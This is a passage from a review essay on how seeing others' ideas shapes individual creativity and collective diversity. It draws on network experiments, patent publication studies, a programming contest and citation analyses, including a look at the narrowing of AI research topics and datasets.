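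Baten and colleagues attribute the similarity to shared sources, but the results from the fixed networks cast some doubt on this explanation. In those networks, all pairs became more alike over the five rounds, and pairs with the same two sources were no more alike than pairs with none in common. This comparison is a better test of whether the sources themselves made the lists similar, because the followers had not chosen them. People who choose the same sources may have similar tastes to begin with, or may pay more attention to ideas they have chosen to see, and the experiment can't rule out either possibility.

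They also built a simulation that shows why it matters how similarly people respond to the same idea. In one version, everyone who sees a given idea responds with a different one, and the group does best if everyone follows the most original people. In the other version, everyone who sees the idea responds with the same one, so if everyone follows the same people, nobody has a rare idea. The real participants were somewhere in between.

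### What people see, and how they see it

Siangliulue and colleagues tried to influence the outcome by controlling how varied the examples were. Participants had four minutes to write birthday messages for Mary, a firefighter turning 50. Most saw three messages from earlier participants. To measure how different the messages were, the researchers had asked other people thousands of questions (is message A more like B or C?) and used the answers to place the messages on a map, with similar ones close together.

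People who saw more varied examples wrote more varied messages, but their messages were not significantly more varied than those of people who saw no examples. The main result is also slightly uncertain because of what looks like a misprint. The paper reports an F statistic of 2.26 and a p-value of 0.028, but an F of 2.26 would mean a p-value of about 0.14. If 2.26 is a t statistic, the published p-value is correct.

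Siangliulue and colleagues measured the variety within each person's own messages, not across people. That variety could have risen while different people's messages became more alike, as with the two villages' folk tales.

People who saw only creative example messages wrote more creative messages than people who saw a random selection, and their messages were less similar to the examples. A dull example such as "Happy Birthday!" may lead people to write something equally dull, whereas a joke about setting Mary's kitchen on fire may remind them of other jokes about fires.

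The rating shown with an example idea can change the example's effect. In four studies, *The Effects of Exposure to Others' Ideas and Their Ratings* (Chen and Althuizen, 2022) found that people had more novel ideas after seeing novel ideas with high ratings or common ideas with low ratings. They produced more ideas after seeing common ideas with high ratings. People seem to infer from the ratings what kind of idea will win approval.

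On some websites that run idea contests, people see dozens of earlier entries. Marketing researchers studied this on Atizo, a European platform where companies hold such contests, by randomly assigning 540 entrants to see either two or ten earlier ideas. Those who saw ten did slightly worse, with an average rating of 3.38 out of 7 for each person's best idea, compared with 3.53 for those who saw two.

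In a follow-up, 400 people listed uses for a brick after seeing 5 or 50 earlier suggestions. When the instructions described the suggestions as competitors, people who saw 50 felt less free to express their ideas, and their best ideas were rated 2.82 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.05 for people who saw 5. When the instructions described the suggestions as examples, seeing 50 had neither effect, and people who saw 50 had more ideas. Only 34 of the 1,794 answers repeated a suggestion that the participant could have seen.

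A further experiment tested changes to the website. Participants' best ideas were better when they saw only four earlier ideas, or when a moderator had sorted the earlier ideas into groups, than when they saw the full list. These results measure how well individuals did, and a contest could discourage its entrants in this way and still end up with a varied pool of ideas.

### Spreading attention more widely

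If many people look at the same few popular sources, one possible remedy is to send some of them to other sources. Baten and his colleagues tested two influences on where people look, and found that the effect depends on which sources people are sent to.

In Baten, Aslin and colleagues' (2021) *Cues to gender and racial identity reduce creativity in diverse social networks*, 180 followers took part in a version of the earlier experiment in which everyone could choose their sources. Half of them also saw avatars that showed each source's gender and race. The odds that these followers kept a source were 82% higher if the source shared their gender, allowing for the originality of the source's ideas. Race had no clear effect. Followers who saw avatars also had more similar ideas than those who didn't, even among pairs with no source in common.

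The researchers favour the explanation that people of the same gender had more similar ideas, so two men who followed different men still saw much the same ideas. But that comparison is based on only 12 sources. The researchers also stopped collecting data in the second of two trials once its results agreed with the first, which makes the agreement less convincing.

Baten, Aslin and colleagues (2021) tested the other influence, popularity, in *Creativity in social networks is enhanced by 'Goldilocks' dispersal of ideators' visibility*. They ran four trials, each with six sources and 72 followers. The followers were divided into four groups that saw the same ideas but differed in what they were shown about follower counts. One group saw no counts, and another saw the true counts. A third saw the counts of the two most popular sources swapped with those of the middle two. The fourth saw the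 whole order reversed, so that the least popular sources appeared the most popular.

The false counts drew followers towards sources that seemed popular, much as the download counts did in Music Lab. Followers also rated those sources' ideas as slightly more creative. When the top and middle sources swapped places, followers produced the largest number of distinct ideas as a group, and their ideas overlapped least. When the order was reversed, followers spread their attention most evenly over the six sources, but their ideas overlapped most.

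If shared sources were the only thing that made ideas alike, one would expect the opposite. Baten and colleagues think that the least popular sources had ordinary ideas, which reminded people of other ordinary ideas. Two people who see different lists of ordinary ideas can both think of the same one, such as a paperweight. The arrangements differed both in how evenly they spread attention and in the quality of the ideas that got it, so the experiment doesn't show that a medium spread is best in general. If all six sources had been equally original, an even spread might have done best.

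### When exposure narrows the range

The case against showing everyone the same example is plausible but has less direct evidence than one might expect. Smith and colleagues found that shared features became more common, which is a step towards homogenisation. In Baten's study, followers who chose the same two people grew more alike, but when the researchers assigned the sources, followers with the same two grew no more alike than followers with different ones. None of these experiments compared a population in which everyone saw the same example with one in which everyone saw a different example, while holding the quality of the examples constant.

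Salience probably matters because a high rating or a large follower count draws many people to the same idea and shows them what to aim for. This can widen the range of ideas if the highlighted idea is unusual. Highly rated common ideas seem more likely to narrow it, since the ratings suggest that the obvious answer is a good one.

The number of examples people see has competing effects. A single uncommon example helped individual designers most, but if everyone in a population has seen only that example, they have little else to build on. A longer list gives people more starting points and makes any two of them more likely to pick different ones. In a contest, it also makes people feel that others have already taken the good ideas.

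All this evidence comes from tasks that take minutes, and most of it from students or paid strangers. Smith and colleagues followed the effect of an example for less than an hour, and such experiments don't show whether it would last a month, or whether people would forget the example and keep the new associations. The participants had little reason to specialise, and no shared history or professional training to make their ideas alike before they began. Many also had an unusual incentive. In the 2020 experiment, Baten and colleagues told participants that only ideas few others had would count, and paid a bonus to those who had the most of them. Outside the laboratory, employees and students often do better by producing work that resembles what succeeded before.

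The influence in Baten's experiments also ran only one way, so a small similarity could not grow as it might in a real group, where people influence each other. Participants also didn't have to build anything with the brick. When an idea has to work, as Maya's cart does, copying a good one has a benefit that a count of unusual ideas does not measure.

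## Laboratory experiments on how problem-solving groups are connected

Researchers can score solutions to a problem, so they can test whether a group that shares everything finds better ones than a group that shares less. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, did this with 144 students in Montpellier, whom they divided into 24 groups of six. Half the groups were fully connected, so after every trial each student saw what the other five had made. The other half were partially connected, with subgroups working mostly apart and occasionally exchanging solutions.

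The students developed a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. They began with six ingredients and could use the same one more than once, which allowed 56 recipes. Each student had 72 trials, and their pay depended on their total score. Two of the recipes also unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Recipes with A1 could unlock A2, which could lead to A3, and a separate path led from B1 to B3. To get further, a student had to mix A3 and B3 in one recipe.

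In the partially connected groups, students worked in pairs and saw only their partner's recipes for the first 36 trials. Then one student at a time visited another pair for three trials and returned to their own pair for three, until everyone had made one visit.

None of the 12 fully connected groups completed both paths. Six found only A3, four found only B3 and two found neither. Seven of the 12 partially connected groups found both A3 and B3, and all seven then combined them. If the way groups were connected made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in 200 such experiments.

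### How a group gets stuck

Derex and Boyd's scoring rule explains why sharing discouraged students from looking for both A1 and B1. The recipes that unlock A1 and B1 each score 48, the most that anyone can get from the original ingredients. Suppose Léa finds A1. The other five see the new ingredient and how she made it, and most of them soon use it. In almost 70% of cases, students took up a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. Any recipe that contains A1 earns at least 63. To look for B1, a student would have to go back to the original ingredients and earn at most 48.

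So all six keep working with A1, and then with A2 and A3. Each discovery raises their scores and makes the other path look worse. After A3 they can't progress without B3, which is three discoveries away, and the recipes leading to it score lower than the ones they already have. On average, fully connected groups produced their best recipe after 35 trials and made no progress in the second half of the experiment.

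Students in pairs copied success in the same way, but they couldn't copy a path they hadn't seen. In one group, the first pair took path B and the other two pairs took path A. Visits between the first and second pairs gave each the discoveries it lacked, and both pairs then combined A3 with B3. An early visit between the second and third pairs gave neither anything new, because both had made the same discoveries.

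Five of the partially connected groups failed. In three of them, all the pairs had taken the same path, so they had no different discoveries to combine. If each pair had chosen its path by tossing a coin, this would have happened in a quarter of the groups, or three out of 12. In the other two groups, the pairs began on different paths, but when the visits started, the pairs that were behind switched to the more rewarding path. The visits therefore removed the variety in these two groups, although they allowed the seven successful groups to combine their discoveries.

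Derex and Boyd designed the task so that participants could make further progress only by combining the paths. Their experiment shows that people can get stuck in this way, but it doesn't measure how many real problems have this form.

### Experiments with conflicting results

An earlier experiment also found that the best arrangement depends on the problem. In *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (2008), Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone asked people to guess numbers from 0 to 100. A hidden curve determined the score for each number, and people could see their neighbours' guesses and scores. When the curve had one peak, fully connected groups did best. When it had several peaks, groups with mostly local connections and a few long-distance ones did better.

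Four years later, Mason and Duncan Watts got the opposite result on a rugged problem. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people searched a map for the most rewarding spot and shared what they found through different networks. Groups did better when information had fewer steps to travel between members.

Derex and Boyd attribute this result to players' ability to move to any spot on the map in one jump. Even if everyone had gathered on a low peak, one lucky guess could reveal a higher one. In the remedy task, no single guess could reach B3, because a student first had to discover B1 and B2.

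If this is right, sparse networks should do better when people can search only one step at a time, even if they don't need to combine separate discoveries. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) had 180 data scientists search this way as they chose which variables to include in a statistical model, for example to predict a company's weekly sales. With 14 variables, there were 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, participants could add or remove a variable or copy someone else's whole model. If a change made their model worse, the software restored the old one.

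Each of the eight trials compared two groups that had the same problem and the same starting models. In the fully connected group, everyone saw the group's four best models. In the other, participants formed a ring and saw only their four nearest neighbours' models. By the end of every trial, the ring had both the better top model and the better average. It found the best possible model in four trials, and the fully connected group never did.

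The fully connected groups had an early lead. In the first round, 64% of their members copied the best available model, and their average score was then 69% better than that of the rings. People in both arrangements spent the same share of their turns exploring, but those who had copied the same model all explored models similar to it. The rings tried 36% more distinct models. Most of the groups had ten members, and no two people in those rings were more than three steps apart, so even a short delay in the spread of good models was enough to make a difference.

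These results support Derex and Boyd's explanation, but the software imposed the main assumptions of Lazer and Friedman's model, including the rule against accepting a worse solution. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sparse networks help under those rules, and weaker evidence about data scientists at work, who can try a completely different model or accept a worse result temporarily.

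How people use their connections may also explain some of the conflict. In the simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), sparse networks did better when people copied the most successful person they could see, while well-connected networks did better when people copied the most common solution.

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) distinguish copying from collaborating in *Copy or collaborate?*. In their model, each person's skill lets them see some possible improvements to a solution but not others. People who copy adopt a neighbour's better solution, while people who collaborate keep their own and ask their neighbours what improvements they can see to it. For example, a doctor with a puzzling patient might ask a cardiologist what she notices, instead of adopting the treatment she gave another patient.

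When people in the model only copied, a line of 16 people found better solutions than a fully connected group. When they only collaborated, the fully connected group did better, because each person could draw on more skills. Groups that only collaborated found the best single solutions but had a lower average, since most members never took up their group's best solution. Even a little copying largely fixed the lower average in the long run.

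Akçakır and colleagues argue that their model resolves the conflict between Lazer and Friedman's result and Mason and Watts's. The model can produce both patterns, but this doesn't show that the people searching the map were collaborating in this sense. They may just have benefited from being able to jump.

Whether people are sharing facts or answers also matters. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2014), in *Facts and Figuring*, measured the two separately in groups of 16 and found that a network that helps with one part of problem solving may harm the other.

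### Taking breaks from one another

A group can also limit contact by sharing less often. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds. Depending on the condition, people saw the other two members' latest routes in every round, in every third round or never.

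In further trials, people could also reload their own best route with one click. The last column of the table gives the results of these trials.

| When people saw the others' routes | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Groups that found the shortest route when people could reload their best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
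| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Without the reload feature, groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups with constant contact, and their average route was just as good. Their average route was also clearly better than that of people who never saw one another's routes, but the difference in how often they found the shortest route (48.3% versus 44.1%) could easily be due to chance. The breaks thus preserved most of the variety that people have when they work alone, while the contact helped those with poor routes catch up.

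Contact after a break also helped the person with the shortest route, even though they had no better route to copy. Suppose Priya has the shortest route so far, but Sam's connects the northern cities more efficiently. If Priya sees Sam's route, she can recombine the two by borrowing that stretch. After two rounds apart, Sam is more likely to have a stretch that improves on hers than if he has been copying her all along.

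The reload feature, which let people return to their best route with one click, removed the benefit of breaks. People with the feature had better routes on average, but their groups tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes. A person's own earlier work can therefore narrow the search much as a neighbour's work can.

### Contact among people who write

Unlike routes and remedies, slogans and stories don't have scores that everyone accepts. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Network Connectivity and Functional Diversity Distribution on Human Collective Ideation*, studied 617 university students who worked on either slogans or stories in groups of about 20 to 25. For two weeks, the students spent about 15 minutes each working day posting ideas on a private site similar to Twitter and commenting on other people's ideas.

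In most groups, each student saw the posts of only four neighbours, and neighbours had some neighbours in common. The researchers used the students' majors and descriptions of their interests to place students with similar backgrounds next to each other in some groups and students with different backgrounds next to each other in others. In some groups, they placed students at random.

Students who wrote slogans for a laptop produced the widest range of ideas when their neighbours in the network had similar backgrounds. Cao and colleagues suggest that this arrangement let different parts of the network explore in different directions. It made no clear difference to the variety of the stories. The researchers had chosen story writing as a task that involves less interaction, and it should matter less who people's neighbours are when they take little from them.

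The most varied groups did not write the best slogans. In all four sessions, the slogan that outside experts rated highest came from the group with random neighbours, while the group with dissimilar neighbours had the highest average rating. Four sessions are too few for a firm conclusion, because even if the three arrangements were equally good, the same one would produce the top slogan in every session about one time in 27.

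Cao and colleagues suggest that like-minded neighbours accept ideas easily because they judge them by similar standards, while ideas among very different neighbours have to meet everyone's standards. This weeds out bad ideas but may also make the remaining ones cautious. Random mixing may fall between these extremes. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

Another eight groups of 20 students wrote slogans while fully connected, meaning that everyone saw the posts of all 19 others. They posted about as many ideas as the students with four neighbours, but their ideas were more alike, and the experts did not rate their final slogans higher. This supports the view that more peer exposure reduces collective diversity, but the fully connected groups took part in separate sessions with different students, and the researchers measured variety with only one kind of embedding.

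### When separation helps

The benefit of separation depends on whether the group can later use the variety that separation preserves. In the remedy task, each path contained something that the other needed, and in the route task, a poor route could contain a good stretch. Bernstein and colleagues expect no benefit on a simple problem that needs little exploration, or on an extremely rugged one, where two almost identical solutions can differ completely in quality. On a problem that rugged, part of one good solution does not help the group find another.

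New discoveries must also come faster than old ones spread. Suppose a pair needs about 30 trials to reach B3. If a visitor with A2 arrives after ten trials, the pair probably has B1 at most and does better by switching to path A. If a visitor with A3 arrives after 36 trials, the pair already has B3 and can combine the two discoveries at once. So a monthly meeting might be rare enough for teams that produce new results every day, but too frequent for teams that need a year to find out whether an approach works.

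Separation also does less harm if small groups don't lose what they know. In the remedy game, the computer kept a record of each student's new ingredients and how to make them, so a pair could never forget A2. Outside the laboratory, small groups can lose skills, as in Henrich's account of Tasmania. Small groups also make discoveries more slowly. Derex and Boyd therefore expect an intermediate amount of contact to work best in real societies.

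*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review of research on animals, humans and machines, describes a study of the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers whose camps occasionally exchange knowledge. The BaYaka use 32 medicinal plants, but no one in the study knew all of them. This fits the idea that partial connectivity lets a society accumulate more knowledge than any one member has, but it doesn't show that the arrangement of the camps is the cause.

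Derex and Boyd also suggest that contact between previously isolated peoples contributed to the rapid spread of new tools in the Upper Paleolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. Archaeologists find more beads and other body ornaments from that period, which may have marked group identity, and more materials carried over long distances. If separation followed by contact was important, populations with more signs of distinct groups should have had more complex tools than equally large populations with fewer signs. Testing this hypothesis requires archaeological evidence, since a computer game lasting about half an hour can only suggest it.

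People may not want separation even where it would help. In the slogan experiment, students in fully connected groups rated their group's ideas more highly and felt they had learned more than students with four neighbours did. In the remedy experiment, the fully connected groups were ahead for the first half, so a manager who compared the groups after 30 trials would have had good reason to connect everyone.

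## Patents, contests and scientific fields before chatbots

Inventors and scientists spend years on a problem, and their careers can depend on the result. Their patents and papers cite related earlier work, so researchers can trace how ideas spread outside the laboratory, although they can seldom control who sees which ideas.

Economists say a knowledge spillover occurs when an inventor, firm or place uses knowledge that someone else produced without paying the full price for it. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) traced spillovers through patent citations. Suppose an inventor in Rochester, New York, patents a camera lens, and 10% of the later patents that cite it also come from Rochester. This may only mean that Rochester has many lens makers. So Jaffe and colleagues matched each citing patent with a control, a patent in the same technology class and from about the same time that did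 not cite the original. If 4% of the controls come from Rochester, the six-point difference suggests that people nearby were more likely to learn about the lens.

The citing patents came from the same area as the original more often than the controls did, especially when the area was a single city and its suburbs. This localisation faded very slowly. But the result depends on how closely the controls match. In 2005, Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean chose controls from narrower technology classes and found no clear localisation within the United States, though inventors still tended to cite patents from their own country. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, which applies the method to patents granted between 1976 and 2006, therefore uses several measures of technological closeness to choose its controls.

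If inventors learn mostly from people nearby, each region has its own common sources. Inventors within a region may grow more alike while the regions stay different from each other, as the separate worlds in the Music Lab experiment did. The slow fading would then be like opening the road between the two villages very gradually.

But a citation is weak evidence that two inventions are alike. A patent has to be new, so inventors often cite earlier patents to explain how theirs differs. Patent examiners also add citations to work the inventor may never have seen. Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman found in 2006 that examiners had added about two-thirds of the citations on the average US patent. And two inventors who learned from the Rochester lens may have used it differently, one making it cheaper and the other putting it in a surgical instrument.

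### Publishing patents sooner

A change in American law allowed economists to study more directly how alike inventions are. Until 2000, the US patent office kept each application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average, and it never published applications that failed. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Congress wanted to stop researchers from wasting money on work that foreign competitors had already done. Twenty-six Nobel laureates opposed the rule in a letter to the Senate because they thought it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

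Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 US patents applied for between 1998 and 2003. Each had a "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office, which had always published applications after 18 months. Anything that affected the invention itself, such as its quality or the dot-com crash, should have affected both twins, but the new US publication rule applied only to the American one. The researchers could therefore compare how outcomes changed for the American and European twins after the law.

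Relative to their twins, US patents received 14.7% more citations over the ten years after publication. They also took 25% to 29% less time to collect their first few citations, though some of this speed-up was automatic, because nobody can cite a secret application. The effects were larger in fields where the office had been slow to grant patents. Before the law, a patent on digital transmission took about 48 months, compared with 19 months for one on artificial flowers or wigs.

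Hegde and colleagues measured how similar patents were by comparing each one with those that other organisations filed in the same technology subclass 19 to 36 months later. Patent offices sort inventions into 7,154 technical groups, and the researchers used the groups each patent belonged to to calculate the cosine similarity of each pair. For each patent, they ranked the later ones from least to most similar and looked at several points in the ranking.

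| Position in the ranking | Average similarity | Change due to the law |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.108 | +12.0% |
| 75th percentile | 0.289 | +3.4% |
| 95th percentile | 0.611 | −2.1% |

Overlap thus rose between distant patents and fell between very similar ones. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the law had taken effect in July 1999, they found no such changes. The version Hegde and colleagues published in 2023 reports the same pattern but estimates that the law sped up publication by about 1.5 years instead of two.

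Suppose a company applies for a patent on a bicycle lock with a folding arm. A competitor developing almost the same lock can now read the application in time to drop or change its project, which makes similar patents less alike. A maker of suitcase locks, who would never have thought of a folding arm, may adapt the idea, which makes distant patents more alike.

In Hegde and colleagues' model, inventors also have a financial reason to avoid duplication. Under secrecy, they have to spend money before they know whether somebody has beaten them. Suppose a patent worth 30 costs 10 to develop, and there is a one-in-five chance that a rival has already filed for the same thing, which would make it worthless. An inventor who can't check first can expect to earn 0.8 × 30 − 10, or 14. One who can check spends the 10 only if nobody has filed, and can expect to earn 0.8 × (30 − 10), or 16.

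Checking also makes modest ideas worth pursuing. If the patent would be worth only 12, the inventor can expect to lose 0.4 under secrecy and to gain 1.6 under disclosure. Disclosure should therefore lead to fewer duplicates but more small advances on public knowledge, which will resemble other inventions that build on the same knowledge.

Other evidence fits this account. After the law, applicants abandoned fewer applications than the earlier trend predicted, and new patents drew on a narrower range of technology classes. These comparisons of US patents before and after the law don't include the European twins, so other events may have contributed to the changes.

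The fall in near-duplicates was small and has another possible explanation. The twin study included only US applications that succeeded, so some near-copies may be missing because examiners used the newly published applications to reject them. The drop in abandoned applications suggests that such rejections don't fully explain the fall. The similarity measure is also crude, since two very different locks can belong to the same technical groups.

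In another respect, the study probably understates the effect of disclosure, because the European office was already publishing the same inventions. A second publication matters only because people mainly search their own country's patents. When Hegde and colleagues used twins from Japan, whose patent office publishes in Japanese, they estimated that the law cut the time to a first citation by 37%, compared with 20% when they used European twins.

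Whether the law reduced collective diversity depends on the measure. Similarity rose except among the most similar pairs of patents, and few pairs are near-duplicates, so the average similarity between pairs probably rose. That average would show homogenisation, but a count of near-duplicates in the same data would show more variety.

### New neighbours in Paris

The patent office publishes to everyone at once, but people also pick up ideas from colleagues nearby. The economist Robert Solow had expected to make his career in statistics, but regular conversations with Paul Samuelson, whose office was near his, drew him towards what he called "more straight economics". Such stories can't show how much proximity matters in general, because people often choose to work near others who share their interests.

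Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied scientists who had little choice about where they worked. From 1997, asbestos removal forced laboratories on the Jussieu campus in Paris to move, often at short notice, in five waves over 17 years. The moves brought 383 pairs of labs into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one.

Pairs of labs that came to share a building became 3.5 times as likely to write papers together. Their rate of collaboration had not been rising before the move, so the labs probably had not arranged to be near existing partners. Catalini also compared the literature that the labs cited, leaving out papers they had written together. New neighbours cited increasingly similar work, but only after two years or more. Labs that were separated cited increasingly different work, even though they had cited more of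 the same work than other pairs in the two years before the move.

This supports the laboratory finding that peer exposure makes people's ideas more alike, and suggests that among specialists the process can take years. It doesn't show that research across the whole campus became less varied, which Catalini did not measure. A lab that gained new neighbours usually lost old ones, so some pairs converged while others diverged.

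The rise in collaboration came mostly from pairs of labs whose topics and reading had overlapped little before. These pairs also produced more of the most highly cited papers after they became neighbours. Catalini suggests that neighbours may use up their best opportunities as they grow more alike, while separated labs may develop new ones. This is close to the argument for partial connectivity, although nobody planned the Jussieu moves for that purpose.

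### Sharing work before it is finished

Inventors and academics usually publish finished work, but others share as they go. Open-source programmers post each change, for example, and laboratories in the Human Genome Project released DNA sequences within 24 hours. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, compared the two approaches in a two-week programming contest on the website TopCoder. Contestants had to write a fast and accurate program for Harvard Medical School to identify the gene segments that make up a genetic sequence.

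The researchers randomly divided 733 people into three groups of similar skill. In the first group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended, though everyone could see the scores. In the second, people could open and reuse every program as soon as its author submitted it. The third group followed the first group's rule for a week and then the second group's.

| | Code secret until the end | Code shared after a week | Code shared throughout |
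|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 (19%) | 43 (18%) | 33 (14%) |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Constant sharing discouraged people from taking part. Those who submitted programs reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 in the group that kept its code secret. Half the prize money in the sharing group went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used, but this was apparently not enough to make up for the risk of being copied. Some people may also have looked at the leading programs and decided they had no chance.

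Three experts identified ten basic techniques in the programs and counted each combination as a different approach. The sharing group tried 30% fewer approaches than the group that kept its code secret. Much of this difference may be due to lower effort, since the sharing group submitted less than a third as many programs and tried more approaches per program.

However, the sharing group showed signs of convergence. Two randomly chosen programs used different approaches 85% of the time in the sharing group and 90% of the time in the secretive group. These rates are what you would expect from about seven equally common approaches in the sharing group and ten in the secretive group. Over the two weeks, most people's scores in the sharing group rose together, close to the best score so far, while scores in the secretive group rose and fell independently.

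Yet the sharing group produced by far the best program, whereas in the remedy game full connection left every group stuck. One likely reason for the difference is that the programmers could combine what they copied. Nearly all of those who submitted programs had studied other people's, 34 on average, and could take one part from each. They also happened to converge on a good approach. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that on a rugged problem, the same process could trap a group in a poor one.

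Only one group worked under each rule, so chance could have played a large part, as it did in making different songs popular in different Music Lab worlds. The group that shared after a week makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation, because it fell between the other two in its number of entrants, programs and approaches, and in its best score. Its median score was the highest of the three, which would fit the idea that people benefit from working apart before they share, but one group is weak evidence for that.

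### Online journals and crowded fields

Scientists used to find many papers by leafing through journals in a library. In 2008, the sociologist James Evans argued in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* that online access had narrowed what they cited. He used a database of 34 million articles and records of when journals put their issues online. As more back issues went online, authors cited newer work and fewer different articles, and a larger share of their citations went to a small number of articles.

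This is surprising because online archives give researchers access to far more papers. Evans suggested that people who browse in print come across work they weren't looking for, while people who search online quickly find the prevailing opinion and follow links to the papers that support it. A search engine that puts popular papers first may have the same effect as the Music Lab list that ranked songs by downloads.

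Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault challenged this a year later. They counted the citations that papers published between 1900 and 2005 received in their first two and five years, and found that citations had become more widely spread. In 2014, researchers at Google Scholar reported that the share of citations going to articles at least ten years old had grown since 1990, reaching 36% in 2013.

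Both sides could be right, because Evans estimated the effect of online access separately from other influences, whereas his critics described the overall trend. If authors were writing longer reference lists, for example, they might have cited a wider range of papers even while online search was leading them to the same ones. But this defence relies on Evans's statistical model to separate the influences, because the overall record does not show the narrowing he described.

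The number of papers may matter more than how people find them. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a field published more papers each year, a growing share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited. In electrical engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received about 9% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and about 17% when it published 100,000. The list of most cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely to ever join it.

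Chu and Evans's explanation is that researchers can't read everything published in a large field. Someone who has time for 200 papers a year can form her own view of a field that publishes 1,000, but in a field that publishes 100,000 she has to rely on the ones everybody knows. Authors then link their work to the same famous papers so that busy reviewers can see where it fits. A new idea also has less time to attract a following before thousands of newer papers draw attention away from it. The famous papers therefore become a common source, even though the field as a whole is producing more work.

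This finding conflicts less with Larivière and colleagues' than it may seem. They counted only the citations a paper received in its first few years, which left out most citations to old classics. They also looked at broad areas such as medicine, where attention could become more concentrated within each subject while spreading over more subjects.

Papers can cite the same work and still contain different ideas. Thousands of biologists may use one statistical test, and cite the same paper for it, while studying thousands of different organisms. Chu and Evans also found that in large fields, later authors who cited a new paper were more likely to cite the older work it built on as well, which suggests that new papers seldom replaced their predecessors. This is better evidence that research was keeping to established paths, but it is still based on citations rather than the papers' content.

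### Topics and datasets in AI research

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted AI papers by topic, using a statistical method that finds words which tend to occur together, and measured how varied the topics were. The variety had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving private companies tended to be less varied than academic research, and more influential. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning, in which networks of artificial neurons learn patterns from large amounts of data, and did less work on other methods, on the social effects of AI and on uses in fields such as health.

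A pause in the growth of variety is noteworthy in a field that was attracting so many new people and so much money, although it is not homogenisation. Klinger and colleagues attribute such narrowing partly to feedback. Deep learning benefited from graphics chips developed for video games. Its early successes attracted investment, which paid for more data and computers, and these gave later researchers more reason to choose deep learning.

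They also cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers can improve the dominant technology or keep developing an alternative. Each has a strong incentive to work on the dominant one, although society would benefit if some worked on the alternative. The doctor who hesitates to test an unpopular treatment faces the same problem.

Deep learning was itself once a neglected approach. Many of its main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s but needed hardware and data that only became available in the 2010s. If everyone had given up on them before then, there might have been little to revive. The AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum hoped his own less fashionable work would have a similar history, though he thought it "might take another couple decades".

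Deep learning has become far more capable since Klinger and colleagues wrote, so the field may have been right to converge on it. That success doesn't show what other methods would have achieved with the same money. But it does make it harder to show that the field lost something by converging than it seemed in 2020, when critics could point to serious weaknesses in deep learning.

AI researchers also share datasets, which they use both to develop a method and to show that it works. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) argued that one popular archive at the University of California, Irvine, had led researchers to put too much effort into sorting items into categories and predicting numbers. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues found that researchers working on most kinds of task had concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and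 2020, though language research was an exception. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

Reviews of two neighbouring fields give mixed evidence on whether researchers rely on the same datasets. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) covers 204 papers that use data about students, and finds that a few datasets come up repeatedly. But two of the popular ones, both winners of a prize for datasets, were each used only six times, so use is much less concentrated than in a field dominated by one dataset. In research on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the way nerve cells signal, *LAND* (2026) finds that the typical paper cites a single dataset. Each method is therefore tested narrowly, but the field as a whole may still test its methods on a wide range of data if different papers use different datasets.

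Sharing a dataset also lets researchers compare methods, which sharing an idea does not. If ten teams test ten methods on ten datasets, nobody can tell which method is best. Smaldino and colleagues assume in their models of transient diversity that everyone agrees on which solutions are better, and a shared test is one of the few ways to reach that agreement. But researchers may abandon methods whose strengths the test doesn't measure.

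### When it pays to be different

Boudreau and Lakhani point out that people who see a rival's unfinished work might look for an approach that nobody has taken, or they might adopt the rival's approach because it has proved itself. Their choice depends largely on what the second person to use an idea can expect to gain.

In their contest, a programmer could copy the leading program, improve it slightly and win. The remedy game also rewarded copying, because a recipe earned the same score however many students used it. Under patent law, the second company to develop the same invention usually gets no patent. This may be why publication made similar patents less alike, while the programmers' work became more alike. The law has no such effect on inventions that are merely related, and these became more alike.

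Patents also give inventors some protection after disclosure, which may explain why earlier publication did not discourage them as sharing discouraged the programmers. The 1999 law let inventors claim royalties from anyone who used a published invention before the patent office granted the patent. Contrary to the Nobel laureates' fears, Hegde and colleagues found that firms increased their research spending more when the law sped up publication of their patents by more. An additional speed-up of about 16 months was associated with a 4% increase in spending.

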